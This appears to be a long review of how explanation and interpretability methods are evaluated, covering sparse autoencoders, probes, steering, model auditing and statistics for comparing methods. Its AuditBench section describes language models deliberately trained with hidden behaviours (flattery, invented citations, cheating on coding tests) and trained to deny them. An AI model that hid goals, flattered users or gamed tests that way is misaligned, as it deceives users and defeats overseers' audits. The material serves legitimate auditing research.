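The main score is limited to the range 0 to 1. Suppose a healthy agent earns 100 points and the broken one earns 20. If the coder raises this to 60 without an explanation method and to 80 with one, the repair scores are 0.5 and 0.75, and the method gets credit for the difference of 0.25.

The coder without an explanation method is in effect a direct baseline, and a demanding one, because it can still read the source code, run experiments and retrain the agent. Giving a coder a plain description of the fault would show how much of the difficulty lies in the repair itself. Rachum and colleagues plan at least six runs for each combination of fault and method. They expect some methods to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. EvalXRL could detect such harm, because nobody trains the coder to discount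 misleading explanations.

Rachum and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether language models respond as people do, and suggest interviewing about 12 programmers to check. They expect that a method that fails with a language model probably won't help a human. That is doubtful for visual explanations, because an engineer watching a video of an agent might immediately see something that a language model misses in a table of numbers. Scores would also depend on the instructions and examples supplied with each method, so a good method with poor documentation could score lower than a worse one.

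The difference between people and language models matters less if a language model is the intended user. Rachum and colleagues point out that coding agents already do part of the work of machine-learning engineers. If a team leaves its debugging to such an agent, a trial with human engineers would be a proxy and EvalXRL would test the real user, though still on planted faults.

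## Do methods that look inside language models beat simpler alternatives?

Methods that look inside a language model usually do worse than simpler ones when the user can say in advance what to look for. The case for them is stronger when the user can't, but in one direct comparison of this kind, a language model that only read the studied models' answers did about as well. The methods that look inside still accomplish many of these tasks, so the experiments give some clear examples of methods that work but aren't the best.

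### Features, probes and steering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Most of these numbers respond to several unrelated concepts rather than to a single one such as "Golden Gate Bridge", so reading them one by one reveals little.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the activations in a more readable form. It turns an activation x into a longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and then uses those features to build an approximate copy of x, called x̂. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give a basic version of the loss that training minimises:

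loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sum of the sizes of the features, weighted by λ. Suppose an activation is the pair (3, 4), and the SAE has three features for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Setting the first two features to 3 and 4 copies the pair exactly, and so does setting only the third feature to 5. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so minimising the loss favours using the single feature.

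Training an SAE requires no labels. A language model then reads the passages that most strongly activate a feature and proposes a name for it. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 617 XAI papers and found that concept-based explanations, which include SAEs, were the most common topic.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that instead starts from texts labeled by whether they contain a concept. It learns how much weight to give each number in the activations. Difference in means, an even simpler method, subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. The result is a direction that represents the concept.

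Steering adds a multiple of such a direction to the activations while the model writes, which pushes the text towards the concept. Anthropic amplified an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and got a chatbot that always mentioned the bridge in its answers.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with prompting and fine-tuning, the usual ways to control a language model. They used two layers from each of two Google Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the published names of its SAE features.

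In the detection task, a method has to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Some of the test texts are deliberately tricky because they use a related word in a different sense. The score is the AUC, as in the test with coughs, and random guessing gets 0.5.

In the steering task, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero.

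| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

An SAE feature chosen by its name can detect concepts clearly better than guessing, so it can do the task, but it does much worse than a probe, a prompt, or even a classifier that only counts words and never uses the model's internals. Choosing the feature with labelled texts closes most of the gap, but it gives up the SAE's main advantage, which is that it needs no labels. The labels also cost very little here. Wu and colleagues used 144 training texts per concept at a stated price of under $0.00006 each, which is less than a cent per concept.

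The SAE probably works for steering too, though only a little. It scored above zero, whereas an answer without steering would usually score zero because it would seldom mention the concept. Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE. The best method also depended on the task, since the linear probe was nearly the best at detection but one of the worst at steering.

Wu and colleagues also adapted two feature attribution methods to the detection task, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. Their results were 0.426 and 0.246, both worse than guessing. But reversing the Gradient × Input scores would raise its result to 0.754, above the SAE's 0.695. Its low result therefore reflects how the benchmark turned attributions into a detector as well as how much information they contain.

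### Better names for the features

The SAEs may have done poorly partly because some of their features were misnamed. A language model names the features, and when a name is wrong, AxBench tests the feature on a concept it doesn't represent. Probes don't have this problem because they learn the concept from labelled texts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic names often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts.

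In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) named the features differently. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag and inactive on others. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum and used them to steer the larger Gemma model.

On several forums, SAE steering scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features using the original names, the results were again poor, so the improvement came from choosing and naming the features better. "SAE steering" therefore refers to more than one method, as "SHAP" does when the baseline isn't specified.

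The claim in their title, that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", needs some qualification. They compared their best-matched features with LoRA's average over all the AxBench concepts, and didn't train LoRA on the new topics. When they reran prompting on the new topics, it still won, and it scored higher than before, perhaps because the new names were simpler.

SAE steering nearly matched prompting on the rating for the concept alone, so most of the remaining gap must have come from relevance and fluency. That fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of steering as "controlled damage" to the model. They consider steering more useful in research than in a product, since researchers can use it to test whether a feature has the effect its name suggests.

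### Probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs add anything to engineers' existing tools. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained ordinary probes on Gemma 2's activations, using logistic regression and four other standard techniques. They also trained SAE probes on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

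They then imagined two engineers, one with only the ordinary probes and one with the SAE probes as well. Each engineer picks the probe that does best on validation data, and the researchers score that probe on new test data. This comparison is more useful than a ranking of averages, because a tool that is worse on average can still help if an engineer can tell when to use it.

The engineer with SAE probes chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks and had a slightly lower average score than the engineer without them. An extra option can lower the score because a probe sometimes scores best on the validation data by luck.

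SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement on average when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled. Kantamneni and colleagues tried training sets as small as two examples, classes split as unevenly as 5% to 95%, and data with up to half the labels flipped. SAEs might be expected to help more in these conditions, since a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn false patterns than one that uses thousands of raw numbers. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

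In a later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers add that an SAE's reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for its performance on the tasks people care about. Developers had largely used reconstruction error to judge whether SAEs were improving.

### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) ran a similar test on a single safety task, training probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2. The training data included some jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests, and the final test used different ones. The researchers had expected a probe using a few SAE features to do better on the new jailbreaks than a probe using all the activations.

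The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it well but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The problem is partly that an SAE copies the activations incompletely. A linear probe trained on the copies scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar data than one trained on the originals. With the SAEs that were trained further, the gap was 0.039. The rest of the problem is harder to explain, but "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may not have learned the necessary concepts.

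The team lowered the priority of SAE research, citing these results and negative ones from other groups. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, replied that such tests provide little evidence about SAEs in particular. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not make a better classifier, because a rule based on a few readable concepts may not generalise better than one based on everything. He also argued that a linear probe used only as a classifier should count as a baseline without interpretability. On that view, the experiment showed a direct baseline outperforming an explanation method.

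SAEs did help the DeepMind team with debugging. When the researchers checked which features best separated harmful from harmless requests, one of them appeared to respond to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. The researchers removed this and similar differences before they ran the comparison, so the SAE helped produce the linear probe's near-perfect score.

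Nobody had planted this spurious correlation, and Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed it with linear probes alone. But they point out that Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults without an SAE, by reading the texts that an ordinary probe responded to most strongly. The evidence supports the claim that SAEs can find faults in a dataset, but not that they are the best tool for it.

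### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues offer the main defence of SAEs. They argue that SAEs should be more useful for finding unknown concepts than for detection and steering, where the user already knows the concept and has many good ways to act on it. For example, a probe can't answer "What do popular headlines have in common?" because nobody knows which concept to train it on.

They also explain why a flawed SAE might still be good at discovery. A feature for "protests" that misses half the headlines about protests is a bad detector, but it can still suggest that headlines about protests attract more readers. A researcher can then test this by labelling the headlines directly. This test doesn't depend on the SAE, so mistakes are easier to catch.

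One of their two main examples is a method that finds the SAE features that best predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and turns them into hypotheses. They report that it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, and that people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. This is a claim of superiority over a suitable baseline, though one of the defence's two lead authors also led the study of this method.

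In the other example, a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose lines end in "grab it" and "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model had chosen the rhyme before it wrote the second. Experiments that altered the features supported this. Reading the finished couplet could not have revealed when the model chose the word. The example is good evidence that SAE-like methods can answer questions about a model's internal process, but it did not compare them with other methods.

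The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the published results well, perhaps partly because Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them. They don't claim the distinction is strict, and they accept that SAEs may also be useful for known concepts. It also doesn't hold for every explanation method. In the experiments on image models, the methods did better on spurious signals that the tester already suspected.

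### Asking a language model to read the answers

A fair test of whether a method can discover things needs a simple baseline that can also discover things. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a baseline in a test where the task is to find how two language models behave differently, without being told what to look for. Developers want to know how a model's behavior has changed after they update it.

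Both models answered the same 1,000 requests, taken from real conversations with chatbots. In the simple method, a third language model compared each pair of answers and listed the differences, and the researchers grouped and summarised these differences. In the SAE method, a separate "reader" model with an SAE processed all the answers, and the features whose frequency differed most between the two models became hypotheses. The researchers tested the hypotheses from both methods on 500 new requests.

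The two methods' hypotheses scored about the same for how often they applied, how often they pointed to the right model and how interesting they were, but the simple method described differences at a more useful level. For example, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. The simple method's hypothesis was that the model used tables to organise information, while the SAE method's was that it used more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that draw the tables.

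Two of the three comparisons involved models with a planted behaviour. One model had learned to give risky financial advice, and both methods revealed that its advice was harmful. Only the simple method revealed that its answers had also become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The other model had learned to assume that its user was a woman, and neither method revealed this. Kempf and colleagues later found that the assumption never appeared in the answers they had collected.

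These results weaken the claim that SAEs are especially good at discovery, but they don't settle whether looking inside a model helps. The SAE in this experiment examined the reader model's activations, not those of the models being compared. It was used to analyse text, so, like the alternative method, it could not find a behaviour that didn't show up in the text. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption about gender.

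The simple method may become harder to use when there is more text to compare. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) developed the SAE method that Kempf and colleagues adapted. They also built a language-model baseline that compared one model's answer with several others at a time. The resulting lists of differences could be too long for a language model to read at once, so they had the model summarise the lists in batches.

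### Auditing models with planted behaviours

An audit looks for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model, which is close to debugging in the sense used for image classifiers. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for auditors to practise on. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests.

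The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, either by only showing it good denials or, in a harder version, by also penalising confessions. These combinations gave four models for each behaviour.

The auditor was an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

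The most successful tools made the model write something other than a normal answer. In text completion, the model continues text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. Each tool had a basic version and an assisted version, in which another language model generated many varied prompts.

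| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0 |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6 |
| Basic versions of these three techniques | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

None of the three best tools looks inside the model. SAEs provided little benefit on any of the four types of model. Steering towards honesty did harm because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, which misled the auditor.

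The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. For models trained on documents and given the easier concealment training, the five tools that look inside the model raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models given the harder concealment training, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points. On the most difficult type, which combined training on example conversations with the harder concealment training, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points. A benchmark with only the first type would have made the five tools look helpful in general.

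Audits of a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation resemble the hospital example with its 20 classifiers. An auditor that could only chat with the model discovered this scepticism in 1 of 16 audits. With an SAE, the auditor succeeded in 8 of 16, after features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. So the SAE worked, but three other tools did much better. The auditor succeeded 14 times with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, 15 times with assisted prefilling, and 15 times with assisted text completion.

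Even this success calls for some caution, because Sheshadri and colleagues picked it as a highlight from many combinations of model and tool. They had also used this behaviour, with the same kinds of training, while developing their tools.

### Why useful evidence didn't help the auditor

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the auditor. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that fits only the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the auditor still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Even when the tool was basic text completion, which needs no knowledge of the model's internals, the auditor did not use it at all in two-thirds of the audits.

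AuditBench therefore tests a tool together with the agent that uses it and how the researchers package its output. This packaging differed between tools. The assisted tools could generate new prompts in response to the auditor's hints, but the SAE tool reported on a fixed set of 50 general prompts, so it might miss a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use a tool well.

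Looking inside the model did clearly beat questioning it in another experiment with an AI auditor. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The differences in the first few tokens of unrelated text were enough to reveal the subject. They report in their summary, *narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, that an agent with these differences "far outperforms" agents that can only question the model.

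This claim that the method beats alternatives uses the right kind of baseline, but the setting favours the method. The auditor needs a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, which a company checking its own model would have but an outside auditor often would not. The signal also gets weaker when developers mix unrelated conversations into the training data.

Activation oracles have a more mixed record. In AuditBench, they beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that current oracles give vague or made-up answers. They are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may infer what text the model was reading and answer from that. Better training made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that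 oracles don't yet give AI auditors clear gains.

There is less evidence from human auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. This shows that people can succeed at such a task with the tools they had, but not which tool was responsible. Marks, who led the exercise, later said that searching the training data by meaning, which requires no access to the model's internals, had been a good baseline for the task. Human exercises are also hard to repeat because people who know the answer can't take part again.

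Nearly all these audits involve behaviours that researchers planted by fine-tuning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that a tool's gains on such models may not carry over to naturally arising behaviours. If anything, planting could favour tools that look inside the model, because narrow fine-tuning tends to change a small and readable part of the activations. Faults that emerge gradually during ordinary training might leave signs that are much more spread out.

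## How should explanation methods be compared for a given job?

A good comparison starts with the job and tests whether each method helps with it at all before testing which helps most. Most papers now rank methods on proxy measures without first testing whether they help with the job, and many people choose a method because it is convenient.

### How people choose methods now

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 XAI papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, using a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. By the model's count, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method and 74% compared their work with existing methods, but only 11% included a user study. So at least 63% must have compared methods without a user study. Many of these relied on faithfulness tests, which 56% of all the papers reported.

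The percentages are approximate, since the researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. The 11% is far above the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues found, presumably because this survey left out papers that only mentioned explainability in passing.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 people who had used explanation methods, about 70% of them academics. Respondents could give several reasons for their choice of method. Eighteen said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and 10 said rigorous research supported it. Eight hadn't known which method to choose, and 15 hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation.

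Even so, 26 of the 34 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. This is weak evidence that the methods worked, because the fraud analysts also felt more confident in their decisions with explanations, but their decisions were no better. If nobody has shown which method is best for a job, it is reasonable to choose one because it is well documented and easy to use.

To improve matters, Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist of five questions for any paper on explainability:

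1. Does it define precisely what the explanation is for and who will use it?
2. Could an experiment prove its main claim wrong?
3. Does it test whether the explanation is faithful, in a way that fits the stated purpose?
4. Does it describe a concrete real-world use, rather than a vague benefit such as "helps trust"?
5. Does it test the method with people in the intended setting or, if that is impossible, with a proxy that other researchers have validated for the task?

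If researchers followed this list, they would produce much better evidence for capability claims. The list is less useful for choosing between methods, because it doesn't require a direct baseline, a fair choice of competing methods or a large enough sample. A paper could meet all five points and still recommend a method that does worse than rerunning the model on altered inputs.

### A procedure for comparing methods

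The experiments on bugs, benchmarks and fraud suggest a procedure that builds on the four elements Amarasinghe and colleagues require of a realistic test and adds rules for comparing several methods.

1. **State the setting and the decision.** Write down the application, data type, model class and users, and what the users will do differently depending on the result.
2. **Choose the outcome measure in advance.** It should reflect what each kind of mistake costs. Decide too how large a difference would change the choice of method.
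3. **Include null and direct baselines.** Without a null baseline, the winner may be useless. Without a direct one, it may be unnecessary.
4. **Tune each method equally.** Give every method the same time, computing budget and practice data, and give users the same training with each.
5. **Test capability first.** Compare every method with the null baseline, and drop those that show no useful gain.
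6. **Compare the survivors.** Use new cases, because the top scorer in the first round probably owes part of its score to luck.
7. **Limit the claim to what the test covered.**

### Checking a chest X-ray classifier for hospital markings

Hospital markings are a realistic worry in chest X-rays. *ExSum* (2022) describes a COVID-19 dataset in which most positive images came from a hospital specialising in pneumonia and had its name as a watermark, while most negative images came from elsewhere and had no watermark. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) lists stripes and medical devices as other possible false cues in a large chest X-ray collection.

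Suppose a hospital group wants a method for checking classifiers that detect an enlarged heart from chest X-rays. The classifiers are convolutional networks whose internals the group can inspect. The group's own engineers will use the method to decide whether to approve each classifier or send it back to its developer.

The group must also say whether the engineers will know which marking to look for. In this example, they don't know. This matters because in tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the best method for a known tag was the worst for an unknown one.

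The group needs test classifiers with known faults, which it can make by adding a marking to the X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts and training networks on the result. *Attri-Net* (2024), which presents a model designed to explain itself, did this with the text "CXR-ROOM1". The text then appeared clearly in the model's explanation for an enlarged heart and faintly in its explanation for edema, a build-up of fluid, although the experiment had not linked the text to that diagnosis. The paper suggests that this happened because the two conditions tend to occur together. A planted fault can evidently spread to other diagnoses, so the group should check each output directly before it treats a classifier as free of the fault.

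Half the test classifiers should be fault-free, because heatmaps sometimes highlight a tag that the model ignores. The group can train these classifiers on X-rays in which the markings are equally common with and without the disease. The markings should include tags, stripes and devices in different places. Otherwise the engineers will soon learn what to look for, and the test will measure how well they confirm a fault they already expect.

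The simplest outcome measure is the share of classifiers that the engineers sort correctly. It counts approving a faulty classifier and rejecting a sound one as equally bad. If a missed fault could harm patients, the group should give it more weight, as the fraud researchers did with missed frauds.

Two null baselines are useful. Some engineers see only the classifier's predictions, and others see heatmaps from a different classifier. The mismatched heatmaps look convincing but contain no information about the model under test, so they show whether merely having a heatmap changes people's decisions. For the direct baseline, engineers cover the corners, borders and devices in the X-rays, rerun the classifier, and compare its accuracy between hospitals.

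Equal tuning matters because a careless set-up can make a good method perform badly, as may have happened to LIME in LATEC's image tests. The hospital group could set aside some practice classifiers and spend the same number of hours tuning each method on them. If the engineers will use every method with its default settings, the group should test those settings instead and report that it did so.

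If a method wins, the group can claim that its engineers sorted these convolutional networks more accurately with that method than with the others it tested. This result wouldn't show that the method is best for medical images or for faults unrelated to markings.

### Why it costs more to show that a method is best

Suppose the engineers sort 50% of the classifiers correctly without explanations, 70% with method K and 75% with method L. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for how many cases each arm of such an experiment needs:

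n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and p̄ is their average. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a significance level of 5%, meaning a 5% chance of declaring a difference when none exists. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size if it exists.

| Comparison | Success rates | Cases per arm |
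|---|---|---|
| Does method K work? | 70% against 50% | about 90 |
| Is method L better than method K? | 75% against 70% | about 1,250 |

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. The difference between L and K is a quarter of the difference between K and no explanation, so it should require 16 times as many cases. The actual ratio is about 13 because success rates near 75% vary a little less from sample to sample than rates near 50%.

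Comparing L with more methods takes even more cases. Suppose L is compared with four methods that each reach 70%, and the group tightens its significance level to account for the four comparisons. It then needs almost 1,800 cases per arm, or about 8,900 in all, compared with fewer than 200 to show that K works.

Testing capability first can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. With six methods and one null baseline, a first round of 93 cases per arm takes 651. If two methods pass, comparing them takes about 2,500 more. Comparing all six from the start in arms of 1,250 would take 7,500.

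A method with a true success rate of 60% would have only about a 28% chance of passing the first round. The group can reasonably drop a method that fails that round, but it shouldn't report that the method doesn't work.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. The group learns less from 20 answers by one engineer than from one answer each by 20 engineers, because a careless engineer will be careless throughout. Testing both methods on the same classifiers can reduce the number of classifiers required. If L alone succeeds on 10% of them, K alone succeeds on 5%, and both succeed or both fail on the rest, about 470 classifiers would be enough. Each classifier would need a different engineer for each method, since an engineer who has already judged it may remember it.

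A group that can't collect enough cases can instead calculate how large a difference it could detect with the cases it has, as Hickey and colleagues suggest. With 20 classifiers per arm, it would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting even the 20-point gain from method K.

Often the group doesn't need to know which method is best. If K and L both pass the capability test, and a five-point difference wouldn't affect the group's decision, it can choose whichever is faster or better documented. It should then report that the chosen method works, without claiming that K and L are equally good.

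### Narrowing the list of methods

No group can test every published method with its engineers. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021) proposes an "ID card" for each method. The card records which models and data the method can handle, what kind of explanation it produces, whether code is available, and technical properties such as speed and how much the explanation changes from run to run. A second card records what users need, based on a questionnaire. The questionnaire asks, for example, whether they want to understand one case or the whole system, how long they have to read an explanation, and whether an approximation is acceptable.

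The cards are good for ruling methods out but less useful for choosing among the rest. For example, a hospital that may not show one patient's scan to another can rule out explanations that rely on similar cases. Vermeire and colleagues leave the matching to an expert, because one need may depend on several properties of a method. They presented the cards as work in progress and had not yet checked whether the matching led people to better methods.

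### Unit tests for explanation methods

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) test feature attributions on one small behaviour at a time, as software engineers do with unit tests. They build small neural networks by hand, so they know exactly how each network uses its inputs and can work out what attribution scores to expect.

In one test, some features cancel the effect of others. In another, the weight on one feature depends on the value of a second. In a third, the network computes a logical OR, which is true if any input is true. The table shows the average squared error of some methods' scores, so lower is better.

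| Method | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.175 | 0.000 | 3.287 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.352 |

Shapley value sampling was the best of these methods on cancelling features, and Integrated Gradients was better on the other two tests. An engineer who knows which behaviour to expect in a model could use such results to choose a method. But when Lee and colleagues trained a network on the data with cancelling features instead of building one by hand, the two methods had about equal errors.

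Both Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP estimate Shapley values, so they should agree if they run for long enough. The large gap between them probably means KernelSHAP had too few samples, which is another reason to tune methods equally.

Unit tests can also catch faulty software. On one test, a widely used code library's version of DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues applied the method to the right layer and added a normalisation step that DeepLIFT's inventors recommend. Researchers who benchmarked the library's default version might have blamed the method for a problem in the code.

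One of their image tests resembles the X-ray job. They trained some networks on shapes that appeared equally often against every background, and others on shapes that tended to appear against particular backgrounds. The second group learned to rely on the background. They then measured how much of each heatmap's weight fell on the shape.

| Method | Convolutional network, balanced | Convolutional network, biased | Transformer, balanced | Transformer, biased |
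|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 94% | 52% | 71% | 58% |
| Gradient × Input | 96% | 50% | 71% | 58% |
| Integrated Gradients | 95% | 53% | 68% | 49% |

For convolutional networks, all three methods gave very different results for the two kinds of training. For transformers, Integrated Gradients put the least weight on the shape in balanced networks, so a ranking by that score would place it last. But it also had the widest gap between balanced and biased networks, 18 points against 13. That gap matters more than the score to an engineer who has to tell balanced networks from biased ones.

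Lee and colleagues do not claim to offer a definitive ranking. For most of the hand-built networks, they define the correct score as the effect of resetting an input to a reference value, usually zero. This favours methods that measure the same effect, and a method designed to measure something else can score badly even if it does so correctly.

*Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) gathers tests published by other researchers. Its first version covers more than 20 tests and more than 16 methods. In a typical test, a model predicts 80 if a patient has both a cough and a fever, and 0 otherwise. The two symptoms matter equally, so an explanation method should give them equal scores. In a variant, a cough adds another 10, so it should get the higher score. Tests like these don't require exact scores, which makes them fairer to methods that use different scales.

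Belaid and colleagues run every method once, with its default settings, because they believe that is how many data scientists use these tools. Their results therefore apply to the methods with default settings, and an expert who tuned each method might get a different ranking.

No method passed every one of Belaid and colleagues' tests. Half of the methods had similar overall scores, between 0.70 and 0.85 out of 1, but the gap between a method's best and worst category, such as fidelity or stability, averaged 0.72. A developer should therefore look at the individual tests that resemble the job and give little weight to the overall score. The researchers call this score "comprehensibility", but calculate it from the automatic tests, without asking anyone to interpret an explanation.

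### Choosing a method by task in network security

*Bridging the Explanation Gap in AI Security* (Lukas and Garcia, 2024) comes closer to the full procedure, although it involves no human users. Lukas and Garcia trained four kinds of model to detect malicious network traffic, explained them with LIME, SHAP, Anchors and RISE, and included a random baseline. They also defined tasks for different users, such as a developer who wants to improve the model and an attacker who wants to copy it.

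To test improvement, they removed the features that an explanation method ranked least important and retrained the model. The table shows the change in F1 score, which falls when the model misses attacks or raises false alarms.

| Model | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | RISE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.1% | −0.5% | +0.4% | +0.6% | −3.1% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −1.2% | −1.0% | −0.2% | −0.1% | −4.4% |
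| Neural network | +7.8% | +17.5% | −24.9% | +2.6% | −67.8% |
| Support vector machine | −3.1% | −21.0% | −4.4% | −19.1% | −5.2% |

SHAP was the best method for the neural network but the worst for the support vector machine, where it did much worse than a random ranking. A developer who relied on the neural-network result could have damaged the support vector machine. Even the best method for the support vector machine made that model worse, so the best choice was to remove nothing.

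Another task was to find the features that matter most to a prediction. Lukas and Garcia changed features in the order each method gave and counted the changes needed to flip the prediction. When they replaced features in the random forest with an extreme value, LIME needed 1.5 changes on average, SHAP 5.2, random order 8.7 and Anchors 9.7. When they used the median value, every method needed fewer changes than random order, and SHAP needed fewer than LIME. The replacement value is therefore part of the setting, as it was for the metrics that delete pixels.

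Lukas and Garcia conclude that no method consistently beats the others, and their results support this. But their summary of winners mistakenly lists LIME as the best method for gradient-boosted trees with median values. Their detailed results show that SHAP did better, with 1.004 changes compared to 1.346 for LIME. All their data came from a single collection of network traffic, and their scores are proxies for what a developer or analyst could do with an explanation.

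### Finding out which part failed

When an explanation method fails with users, the cause may be the calculation, the display or the way people learned to use the method. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, recommend testing these parts separately and then together. In LIME, for example, a developer can change how the method divides the input into features, makes altered copies of the input, and turns the results into an explanation.

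They borrow four stages from software engineering. Unit tests check each part alone, integration tests check groups of parts, system tests check the whole tool, and acceptance tests check whether it meets the users' needs. In the X-ray example, the group could first check by computer whether a heatmap changes when a classifier starts to rely on a tag. It could then check whether engineers notice the change, and finally whether they make better decisions about approval. If the heatmap doesn't change, there is no point in running the later tests.

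Technical tests alone are not enough to evaluate a new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation. Sokol and Vogt suggest that they are, because people have already tested that type, but they also warn that results with users tend not to carry over to new contexts. Technical tests can show that the algorithm is correct, but a hospital would still need to know whether its engineers can use the output.

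### Can narrow results add up?

A result that applies only to one hospital's engineers, one kind of network and one kind of fault may seem useless to everyone else. If each team invents its own task and measure, the field could collect thousands of results that nobody can combine. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a single universal benchmark because tasks and users differ, but they also list as an open problem what XAI's equivalent of ImageNet, a shared test for measuring progress, would be.

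If papers leave out the details, readers can't tell why two results disagree. The two fraud experiments are easier to reconcile because both papers report the fraud rate and the separate error rates.

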